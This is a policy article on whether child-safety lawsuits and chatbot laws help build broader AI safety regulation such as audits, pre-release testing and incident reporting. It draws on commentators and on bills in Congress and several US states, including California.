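Nobody prominent seems to argue that the suits themselves are a mistake, but some worry about the laws they encourage. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is glad that legislators take child safety seriously but fears "a patchwork of different laws", according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*. He would prefer a general requirement that AI companies disclose their safety practices and let outsiders audit them, with risks to children as one part of it. Trippenbach and colleagues support campaigns about everyday harms but warn that measures such as parental controls could calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with larger dangers.

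Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, argues in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that AI policy concentrates on the release of models and neglects what companies do internally with unreleased ones. She is criticising government safety testing, not lawsuits, but her point applies at least as strongly to laws about children and chatbots. Even good product rules might not be enough, because a company could obey all of them while running a dangerous experiment in its own laboratory.

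The best counterargument is that child safety creates political support and institutions that would not otherwise exist. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that concern about children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI" when the discussion had been about beating China. He wants companies to test AI products before children use them, as they test car seats. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda. They argue that independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers would help against any AI risk, even if a suicide prompted the law.

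Some bills already address both consumer harm and catastrophic risk. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes examples in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In Congress, Blackburn's bill combined child safety rules with reporting requirements for developers of advanced models, according to Transformer's *The White House is trying to make AI a partisan issue again*. The SAFE KIDS Act, as summarised by the Office of Senator John Curtis (2026), would require annual independent audits and a system for reporting incidents, but only for children's safety. An audit of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether it could help someone create a pathogen, but Congress would find it easier to widen an existing audit requirement than to create a new one.

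California's record gives some support to both sides. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, its companion chatbot law, within weeks of each other, so the chatbot law did not prevent the catastrophic risk law. But a more ambitious children's bill, AB 1064, failed. Its original version would have made developers put their models through a safety audit, the provision most useful for other risks. Legislators removed the audit, and Governor Newsom vetoed the remaining bill because he thought it might amount to banning chatbots for minors. A year later he signed Adam's Law, so SB 243 had not satisfied the demand for stronger rules, but the new law's risk assessments still cover only risks to children.
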